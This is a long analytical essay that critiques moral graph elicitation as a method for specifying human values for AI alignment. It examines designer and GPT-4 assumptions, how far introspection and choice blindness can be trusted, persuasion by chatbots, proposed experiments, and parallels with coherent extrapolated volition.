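Armstrong's agenda needs a weight for each preference, because it combines preferences by adding them up according to their weights. A vague wish to fit in with some standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person, even though the wish is the higher-order preference. He also expects weights to produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies might do charity work and play aggressive online games. Where moral graph elicitation finds no balancing value, it can't determine how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

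One possible reply, in the spirit of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that such strengths often don't exist, so an AI that assigned them would be making them up. Klingefjord and colleagues also cite the philosophers Ruth Chang and Isaac Levi on how to calculate preferences from underlying values, which suggests that strengths might come later. But some trade-offs are definite, and a moral graph has no place to record them. For example, Maya may know that she would give up half an hour of sleep to talk to her sister, but not two hours.

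## The case that the assumptions come from the designers and the language model

A moral graph cannot record Maya's trade-off between sleep and her sister because its designers chose a format that leaves it out. Their choices and the language model's output also settled many other questions before any participant judged a story. On the sceptical reading, these decisions are the normative assumptions that the 2018 theorem requires, and participants only supply answers within a format that others designed.

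### What comes before the first judgment

| Question | Who decides | What another answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a value? | The designers define it, and GPT-4 applies the definition in each interview | A participant could enter a rule such as "never take a life" as it stands |
| What counts as ideology? | The designers define it, and GPT-4 steers the interview away from it | Claims about how everyone should live could compete with the other cards |
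| When are two cards the same? | The designers set four conditions, and GPT-4 judges whether they hold | A looser test would hide differences between people, and a stricter one would split the support for similar values |
| What does "wiser" mean? | The designers | Arrows could disappear or reverse |
| Which pairs do participants compare? | GPT-4 groups the cards, and the software picks three stories for each participant | Arrows could appear between cards that nobody compared |
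| How much agreement makes an arrow? | The designers chose a majority | A higher bar would leave fewer arrows |
| Does wisdom carry along a chain of arrows? | The designers assume so when they use PageRank | Informed Autonomy would slip down the ranking as votes came in, instead of rising to the top |

The designers' line between values and ideology is easy to overlook. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. The prompt they gave GPT-4 to rate participants' opening messages is broader, covering political slogans, attempts to persuade, and "strong normative judgments about the lives of others". The team used these ratings only for analysis, not to remove anyone's value, but they show what kinds of statement the interview was meant to move past. An American abolitionist in 1850 who wrote that nobody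 may own another person would have scored highly for ideology. Yet Edelman and colleagues treat the rejection of slavery as a clear case of moral progress, and criticise models of preference for making it look like an arbitrary change of taste.

The definition of "wiser" is also not neutral, because it does not rely on a final moral standard and some participants believe there is one. Someone who thinks a value is wiser when it is closer to God's will must either set that belief aside or answer a different question from the one the designers intended.

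GPT-4 has the most influence over which pairs people compare, since participants can add an arrow only where it has written a story. In the parenting example, the story describes a move from discipline to curiosity. If most readers had said no, the graph would have had no arrow between the two cards. An arrow towards discipline would have needed another story, perhaps about a talented dabbler who learned to practise every day.

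The majority rule matters because so few people judge each story. Suppose 15 people judge one and all of them answer yes or no. Fifteen is about the most the trial could have averaged. If the population is evenly split, a simple majority will add the arrow half the time. Requiring ten of the 15 would cut that chance to 15%, though it would also remove some arrows that most people support.

Majorities can also conflict with the assumption that wisdom is transitive, even when every participant is consistent. Suppose three people rank three cards from wisest to least wise:

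- The first ranks them faith, autonomy, mentors.
- The second ranks them autonomy, mentors, faith.
- The third ranks them mentors, faith, autonomy.

Two of the three people put faith above autonomy, two put autonomy above mentors, and two put mentors above faith, so the arrows form a circle. Klingefjord and colleagues expect circles where a question is really about power. Nobody in this example wants power over anyone else, and the circle arises because of the voting rule.

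### A claim about everyone becomes a personal value

The published interview behind the Religious Adherence card illustrates several of these decisions. GPT-4 rated this participant's opening message the most ideological of all the answers to the abortion question. The message says that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder. These claims are about God, the baby and the girl rather than the participant.

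The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to see life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings. It then asked for a personal story. The participant answered with a commandment, "Thou shalt not kill", and added that God had never exempted babies from it. When the chatbot asked again, for a difficult decision in which faith had guided them, the participant described the pregnancy scare in college.

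When the chatbot asked what stood out about that time, the participant said that they had matured in their faith and no longer considered themselves pro-choice. This was a real transition story, in which someone had changed their view and thought they were better for it. The chatbot took it as a sign that the participant valued "maturation and reflection", and the procedure had no way to present the story to other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to use real stories from people's chats in future instead of ones that GPT-4 invents. This one would have been an awkward test, because many Americans would deny that the participant became wiser.

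The conversation then turned to the Bible, which the participant said would guide them in almost any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made them feel more confident and more aligned with their values. They said yes, and GPT-4 drafted the card. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which the participant had never mentioned. It includes nothing about killing, a soul or a baby's pain, all of which they had talked about.

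The participant accepted the card only for fellow Christians, but even with that restriction, it replaced their claim about what is wrong for everyone with a preference for helping people live by whatever they already believe. If the girl believed that her Christian faith permitted abortion in her situation, a chatbot following the card would help her act on that belief, whereas the participant wanted it to tell her not to have one.

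The moral graph moved further in the same direction. Religious Adherence ended up in a branch of cards about religion, where the winning card was Faith-Anchored Personal Growth. Under this card, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count it as a success that the winning card is less ideological than the opening message. In a later account of the trial, Edelman and colleagues write that people who began by citing the Bible turned out, on reflection, to attend to things like trusted mentors and a personal relationship with faith and conscience. That may be true of other participants, but this one mentioned neither mentors nor conscience and said, on reflection, that the Bible has the answer.

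### Constraining form without dictating content

Edelman and colleagues can answer the complaint that the method builds in a theory of value by repeating their point that preference comparisons depend on one too. Attempts to correct people's preferences also depend on one. Economists who want to ignore choices made under conditions like addiction must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and philosophers who appeal to what people would prefer with full information must decide what full information is. These judgments come from outside the data, and Edelman and colleagues would rather make them openly.

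The alignment literature supports this case well. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Most used preferences as a stand-in for values (82%) and did not say whose values they meant (91%). The 79% figure is approximate, because pairs of readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. But Smart and colleagues argue convincingly that researchers who train a model on people's preferences have adopted a theory of value, whether or not they mention one. Moral graph elicitation at least defines values explicitly, so people can dispute the definition.

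Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" as an alternative to preference rankings and plain text. A preference ranking records that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Plain text can express any reason, but it can also express a slogan or a passing fad. A thick model restricts what can count as a value or a social norm. It may require that a value has a certain format, comes from real situations or practices, passes some uncontroversial test of usefulness, or improves on another value. Moral graphs rely mainly on the format and improvement requirements. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the institute's announcement, says the approach takes "a principled stand on the structure of human values" instead of being neutral.

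This stand is meant to constrain the form of values and leave their content open. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what people use sentences to say. They also compare it to a type system, the part of a programming language that stops a programmer from, say, adding a number to a name. One can test this claim on the transcript by asking whether the format could have recorded what the participant said.

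Some of what the participant said would have fit the format. Concern for the unborn child could have gone on a card as an attentional policy, such as "chances to protect a life that cannot speak for itself". The limit to fellow Christians could have been a context, since every arrow in a moral graph already has one. The interviewer was at fault because it asked about the participant's decisions and feelings when the participant was talking about somebody else's life. A better interviewer could fix this without changing the theory.

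The participant's other beliefs, that God forbids abortion to everyone and that other religions are false, could not have gone on a values card in any wording. A card records what a person attends to when choosing, so it can show that someone consults God's law but not that the law binds everyone, whatever they attend to. The interviewer's instructions treat a rule as a clue to some good that the rule protects, but many religious believers and some secular philosophers think that certain rules bind us in their own right.

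Edelman and colleagues could reply that prohibitions are norms, which need a thick model of their own. One candidate on their list comes from social contract theory, where people must be able to justify a norm to each other with reasons nobody could reasonably reject. A commandment from a God the listener doesn't believe in is unlikely to meet that requirement. So this constraint also favours some content over other content, and it does so on the question of where moral authority comes from, which is what the participant and other people disagree about.

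The designers may still have chosen reasonably. A chatbot that serves people of every faith may well have to treat religious convictions as personal, much as a tolerant state does. But that is a substantive political commitment, and this participant rejected it each time the chatbot proposed it. Publishing the commitment lets people argue about it but doesn't mean that they share it, and the trial never asked participants whether they accepted the definitions.

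### Whether language models already know human values

Anyone can read the designers' definitions, but GPT-4's contribution is harder to inspect. It interpreted a story about fear and the Bible as being about loyalty, and discipline and curiosity as both being about achievement. These are judgments about the values behind what people say, which the theorem shows nobody can derive from behaviour alone.

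A language model could pick up the results of people's shared assumptions about rationality from text, because people constantly write that somebody acted foolishly or wanted the wrong thing. The theorem still applies, since what people write about each other is behaviour too. The model might predict that most people would call Maya's scrolling a bad habit, but someone would still have to decide to trust their opinion.

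In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that models like GPT-4 had already come close to solving a related problem. Yudkowsky and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long warned that it would be hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish is granted in a way that harms her. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 interprets such a wish as intended and can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. It also reports its judgments when asked, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie or stay silent. He concluded that developers could soon ask a model to evaluate outcomes and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". Barnett did not claim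 that GPT-4 cares about human values.

One commenter reduced the argument to a very short program that queries GPT about what is good. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person needs a great deal of information beyond the person's policy. Once a language model exists, a short program can get much of that information by querying the model. But a program that queries the model about what is good and then does the opposite is hardly any longer, so the problem of the reversed reward function remains.

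Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was always getting the right thing into the AI's own preferences, which an accurate prediction inside the AI doesn't do. Barnett accepted that this difficulty remains but said the same researchers had also expected trouble in specifying the function. Moral graph elicitation only specifies a target, so Yudkowsky's reply is about a step that isn't part of the method.

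Another reply to Barnett, more awkward for moral graph elicitation, is that a program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program is also very short, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack the context for its decisions, while a language model built into the AI could follow its whole train of thought. Moral graph elicitation is rather like many well-planned phone calls. It improves on a single call by asking 500 people and looking for the wisest answers, but their answers cover only three questions. For everything else, a language model has to work out which card applies and what following it would mean.

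Klingefjord and colleagues considered relying on the model more directly. Developers could tell it to judge its own answers by a vague word like "good" or "wise", using what it already knows about that word. They thought this could work but saw two problems. Nobody would know what the model's values were, and nobody could make sure they were the best values rather than average ones or values unfairly biased by its training data.

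The same two problems apply to GPT-4 when it interviews participants, sorts cards and writes stories. Participants can only partly check its work, because they cannot reject a comparison that GPT-4 never proposed, and their objections may change nothing, as with the Religious Adherence card.

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* offers some evidence of whose judgments a model might reflect. It examined a 2021 version of GPT-3, an ancestor of GPT-4 that OpenAI had barely adjusted after its initial training. When asked to summarise texts from different cultures, the model recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. Later models have had far more training in how to respond, so this result is weak evidence of how large the effect is now. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's point that judgments about rationality differ between cultures. An American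 slant would be hard to notice in a trial with American participants, but it could matter much more in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates, where Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how well the method would work.

### How consistently models rank values

Language models can supply the missing assumptions only if their judgments are stable enough. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found some evidence that they are. It asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. Larger models were more decisive, and a single utility function described each one's choices better. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the chance of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

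Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. They tested the 21 possible pairs of principles with six sets of examples, from severe to mild, and presented each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random variation between runs did not affect the results.

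In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fit a single ranking of the principles. In only eight of the 60, the model followed such a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping which wrong came first changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent. Its answers fit a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets, and in six they met the 90% threshold on every pair.

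These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. Seven principles contain 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them rules out a single ranking of all seven. If each group independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of sets would have no single ranking, because 0.99³⁵ is roughly 0.70. The actual rate was 40%. The groups overlap, so they aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model can look very consistent on any given three options and still have no overall ranking of seven.

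The sensitivity to order is harder to explain away, although people show it too. The models also answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their choices more consistent. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out.

Two other findings support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence about moral judgment. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times each. Their answers varied on more than half of the questions about choosing emojis for tweets but stayed the same on mathematical problems. However, many tweets suit several emojis, so this variation may have little to do with values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. This could affect training on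 a moral graph, because a model may apply different values when it rates replies with a single score than when it writes a full reply.

Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can produce an order that wasn't in the original data. When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. A moral graph also pools verdicts from hundreds of people who each judged three stories, so a long chain of arrows may describe a ranking that no participant holds. The scarcity of cycles is therefore weaker evidence of a shared moral view than it first appears.

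Inconsistent models are a bigger problem for Barnett's proposal than for moral graph elicitation, where people, not GPT-4, decide whether a story shows a gain in wisdom. If GPT-4 chose pairs somewhat erratically, the main effect would be some wasted comparisons. A consistent bias would do more harm, because it would leave out the same comparisons every time and the finished graph would look just as orderly. Researchers could look for such a bias by giving the same interviews to several models and comparing the resulting cards, pairs and arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues used only GPT-4, so their trial can't separate the participants' contribution from the model's.

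## How far people's reports and wisdom judgments can be trusted

Participants in moral graph elicitation report what they attend to when they choose, and judge whether someone in a story became wiser. They could be wrong about both, even if GPT-4 had added nothing of its own. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar shortcut, letting people assess their own rationality, but rejected it because such an assessment is "subject to change and re-interpretation" depending on the person's history.

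In 1984, Miller traced differences between American and Indian explanations of behaviour to each culture's idea of what a person is, rather than to differences in experience or information. In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Schuman and Ludwig found in 1983 that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values, and Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2015 that people are partly blind to their own biases.

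Slovic and Tversky's participants heard a case for one answer and then gave a verdict, much like someone reading a transition story. Those who changed their minds may have learned something, or they may have given in to skillful persuasion. The same doubt applies to every arrow in a moral graph.

### What participants thought of the process

After the trial, participants answered survey questions on a five-point scale. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement.

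| What participants reported | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The standard card that replaced their own represented them well | 95% |
| The process represented them well | 89.1% |
| Their value ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| They gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

People whose opening messages were very ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. This is good evidence that participants did not feel the interview was trying to convert them, which matters because a process that people resented would be unlikely to be used to set the rules for a public chatbot.

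People can endorse an inaccurate description of their values, just as they can feel that a horoscope describes them well. Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what was important to them, which could mean that the interview helped them discover a value or that it gave them one.

The 89% figure needs particular care because the question behind it is described in two ways. Participants saw their own card beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their card's position was fair. In an appendix, however, Klingefjord and colleagues write that they asked people with a less wise value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that 89% did. These questions differ because someone can accept that their card's position is fair and still believe that their own value is wiser.

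The stronger version matters to their larger argument. They hope that people could check a superintelligence's moral reasoning, partly because participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others had judged wiser than theirs. Participants' agreement that a card's position is fair supports this hope much less.

Participants' choices among cards from different scenarios are also a form of approval. The software narrowed the pool to the most popular and the newest cards, then picked those most similar to the participant's own. Participants chose cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own scenario, as they would if they simply liked well-written cards on familiar themes.

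For comparison, the team ran two control groups of 300 Americans each on Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. One group repeated the earlier collective constitutional AI exercise of picking rules for a chatbot, starting from 25 of the original statements. The other discussed how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl, starting from 25 opening messages that participants in the main trial had sent the interviewer. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant question.

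The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. In the main trial, a chatbot interviewed participants one-on-one and they ended up with a polished card, while the second control group began with other people's raw opinions about abortion. Being listened to might explain much of the difference. A more informative control would keep the interview and the cards but replace the stories with a simple vote.

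### The rise of Informed Autonomy

Informed Autonomy, the most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, rose under PageRank but not under direct votes. If these participants knew something that the others did not, the PageRank results reflected that knowledge, while a direct vote would not have.

However, the card came up in only about 13 of their 60 conversations (22%). Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often it came up in other people's conversations about abortion. If the rate was also about 22%, the card had no special connection with experience, and its rise shows only that PageRank and direct votes can disagree.

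The 60 conversations also produced 20 different values, so most people with the relevant experience arrived at some other card. The participant behind Religious Adherence arguably belongs in this group because they had a pregnancy scare in college. They later came to oppose abortion, and the graph ranked their card below another. The team could test how robust the result is by adding votes in many random orders and tracking the cards of everyone with relevant experience, not only the most common card.

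### Whether people know what they attend to

A values card can only be as accurate as a person's knowledge of what they pay attention to. The classic case against such knowledge is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. In its best-known experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They described differences between the stockings instead. On this view, people explain their own choices much as a stranger would, by coming up with a plausible reason.

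Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

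Participants' individual correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

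The researchers also tested the idea that people explain themselves as a stranger would. They showed each of several hundred observers all the choices one participant had made, and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although nobody had paid the participants for accuracy. This supports the argument for asking Alice about her poker hand, because people seem to know things about their own choices that a careful observer can't work out from watching.

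These conditions were favourable because the attributes had names, the researchers had told participants to notice how they were choosing, and the questions came straight afterwards. In the moral graph trial, the interviewer might ask about a decision from years ago, and participants had no list of things to attend to. Morris and colleagues add that when a choice involves other people, someone may prefer not to know or admit what influenced them. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it, so an interviewer would have trouble telling whom to believe.

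*Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports weaker self-knowledge in choosing a child's school, a subject closer to people's values. In 16.41% of 2,828 choices, parents would have picked a different school if they had applied the weights they said they used. Their ratings of each attribute's importance correlated with the weights their choices revealed at 0.39 on average. This figure compares parents with one another on each attribute, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes.

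The 2018 problem remains in these experiments. To estimate the true weights, Morris and colleagues assumed a small set of planners, in which people either add up weighted attributes or use some combination of three common shortcuts. Under that assumption, they could show that people report accurately what drives their choices. Accurate reports don't settle whether those things ought to drive people's choices, however, so even a perfect description from Maya of her scrolling would leave that question open.

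### Accepting someone else's answer

People can also fail to notice that an opinion attributed to them isn't theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper peeled off onto the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail now seemed to have supported it. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two reversed ones.

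Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal and often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than the rest. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

These results do not show that people have no real moral views. Participants noticed half the reversals on current issues, and people have some reason to trust a form they have just filled in. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of false answers when the researchers used a conjuring trick, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. One suggested explanation is that people expect computers to go wrong but do not expect answers on paper to change, though the experiments also differed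 in other ways.

People may keep some of their original opinion even when they don't notice that their answers have been reversed. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident in reversed answers even when they had not noticed the reversal. Their voting intentions did not change, unlike those of participants in Sweden.

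Wu adapted the experiment to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies, and four times each, the next page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

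One remedy Wu suggests is for people to state their criteria before they choose. A values card is a list of criteria, so moral graph elicitation may be less exposed to this problem than ordinary ratings. But one step in the procedure closely resembles the swap. Participants whose new card matched an existing one saw the existing card, which GPT-4 had written for someone else. The 95% who felt that this card represented them may have been right, or they may have accepted it because it was well written and came at the end of a conversation about them. Nobody checked by showing participants a card that did not match theirs.

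Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are hard to fake in this format, because only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what to attend to. Choice blindness weakens this argument, since people can give fluent reasons for positions they never held. Participants don't even need to be fluent here, because GPT-4 fills in the details and they only have to approve them.

### Whether a story informs or persuades

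Klingefjord and colleagues compare reading a transition story to taking part in a public deliberation, where people hear one another's reasons before they vote. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story could sway participants. In the trial, every story presented the change as an improvement, and no group read a story about the reverse change. Readers who agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was wise might have agreed just as readily with a story about moving from curiosity to discipline.

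There is now strong evidence that language models can push people's moral judgments toward either rules or consequences. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot and judged it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Each chatbot strengthened people's leaning toward its own way of reasoning and left their leaning toward the other roughly unchanged.

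Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how much they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas alone, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second study with 274 Americans, the stronger leaning towards rules was associated with less willingness to vote for 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion and vaccination. The chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about a policy.

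*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter judgment if the rating was below the midpoint, and for a more lenient one if it was above. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

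The Hong Kong result is the weaker of the two. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this out, but random assignment, which Lyu and colleagues used, is a better safeguard.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five moved people's answers even when no argument came with it. Some readers of a transition story may likewise follow whichever value the narrator ends up with. Warning them might not help much, since Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers told them about the bias.

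A transition story is probably less persuasive than these chatbots, because it is short, it can't answer objections, and readers have to judge a fictional person rather than change their own view. But the experiments show that views produced by persuasion can last for weeks. Participants moved in opposite directions on the same dilemmas and stayed there, so lasting conviction is not enough to justify a judgment that someone became wiser.

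### Experiments that would decide the matter

The most useful experiment would also be one of the cheapest. For each pair of cards, GPT-4 would write one story in each direction, and the software would choose at random which one a participant reads. Let f be the share of readers who say yes to the original story, and r the share who say yes to the reversed one. A simple model splits these shares into a pull from the cards themselves, c, and a pull from the storytelling, s:

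f = 0.5 + c + s

r = 0.5 − c + s

Adding and subtracting these equations gives s = (f + r − 1)/2 and c = (f − r)/2. Here are three invented results for the parenting example:

| Yes to "discipline, then curiosity" | Yes to "curiosity, then discipline" | Pull of the cards (c) | Pull of the story (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.30 |

Readers in the first row are judging the values, while those in the last will approve of any change that a story presents as growth. The actual trial could not have distinguished these cases, because everyone read only the original story and every row would have produced the same arrow. With the second story added, the last row would have produced arrows in both directions. The trial's single small cycle is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since nobody had looked for cycles.

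A repeat with 500 people reading three stories each would give about 750 verdicts in each direction, enough to measure the stories' average effect but not to check each arrow. Each arrow would have only seven or eight readers in each direction, so chance would typically move a share of 80% by about 15 percentage points. A third group should see the two cards without a story, and independent readers should check that the reversed stories are as well written as the originals.

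Retests would show whether the judgments last. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) is a good template. Its participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in 60 scenarios per session over as many as ten sessions. Six scenarios, three of them controversial, recurred with the patients' positions swapped and their features reordered to make them harder to recognise. A retest of moral graph elicitation could repeat the interview with a different language model and check whether the same person gets the same card. It could also vary the order of the questions, which Schuman and Ludwig's result suggests may matter.

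Persuasion can last for weeks, so researchers would need to combine retests with reversed stories. They could randomly assign each participant to read a story in one direction or the other, then ask again a month later, showing only the cards. If people who had read opposite stories still gave opposite verdicts, the stories would have created those verdicts, even though the verdicts were stable.

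The cards need a separate test. In a small share of interviews, the software could show the participant the card of someone with quite different concerns, then explain the switch afterwards. People's approval would be informative if they accepted 95% of matching cards and 20% of mismatched ones, but we would learn very little from it if they accepted 85% of the mismatched ones.

Researchers could also check cards against choices, using the method of Morris and colleagues. Participants would choose between many pairs of chatbot replies that differ in the things their cards mention, and observers would try to guess from the choices alone how much weight each participant gives those things. A mismatch would not automatically discredit a card because, as Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, circumstances or a trade-off with another value can keep people from acting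 on values they hold. Deciding whether the card or the behaviour is the better guide would again require a normative assumption.

Finally, the method needs samples outside the United States. If each country built its own graph, differences could come from the cards, the stories or the translations. Participants in several countries should also judge the same pairs of cards, with stories in both directions checked by local writers. Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians makes some disagreement likely. If the two groups drew opposite arrows between the same cards in the same context, somebody would have to decide which arrow a chatbot should follow, or whether each country should have its own graph. If they mostly agreed even when the stories ran the other way, that would be the best evidence so far that people share the kind of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann were looking for.

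## What the method shares with coherent extrapolated volition

Even if people in every country drew the same arrows in a moral graph, they could all be mistaken. Many free Americans in 1800 thought slavery was normal, and a graph built from their answers might not have corrected that view. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed going beyond people's current judgments by having an AI work out what they would want if they had learned and grown. Klingefjord and colleagues, who date this proposal to 2001, offer moral graphs as an alternative to it. But the two ideas have more in common than that suggests, especially if a superintelligence extends the graph.

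### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, since he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving Fred the box he asked for would not help him much.

To act on a person's volition, an AI needs a procedure that starts from facts about that person and ends with what they would want. Not every such procedure is a good one. Yudkowsky points out that someone could imagine a potted plant in the person's place and read the person's wishes from the waving of its leaves.

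Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust a result. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he wouldn't understand his own extrapolated wishes.

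The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. The extrapolation might show that people would first want to replace the procedure with a better one, or switch it off.

### The conditions one by one

If people knew more, they would lose their false beliefs, but nothing in moral graph elicitation corrects such beliefs. The interviewer never checked whether the participant behind the Religious Adherence card was right about a baby's pain or about God's law. Yudkowsky's proposal at least treats the belief about God's law as a claim that could be true. If some scripture really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would accept it, and the AI would act on that. If not, believers who knew more would presumably give up the belief. The participant might prefer this test to having their claim turned into a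 personal value, although nobody knows how to run the test.

If people thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, they would see solutions that they now miss. In his example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Participants in the moral graph trial had little time to think, so the method relies on someone having already done the thinking, and it can't work for questions that nobody has thought through.

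The two ideas are closest on the next condition, that people were more the people they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and with less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The moral graph interviewer also looks for something better behind a person's first answer, and can ask about people they admire. However, the interviewer has to rely on what Fred reports. He would talk about protecting Steve's victims, and his card might list "chances to stop someone who hurts others". Fred's own wish to be a better person also sets the direction of the extrapolation, whereas other people's verdicts on a fictional character set the direction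 in a moral graph.

Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together." Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people would argue with and influence one another, rather than what each would decide alone. The AI might leave out some influences, such as trashy television. But participants in the moral graph elicitation trial never spoke to each other. They learned about other people's values from cards and stories that GPT-4 had written.

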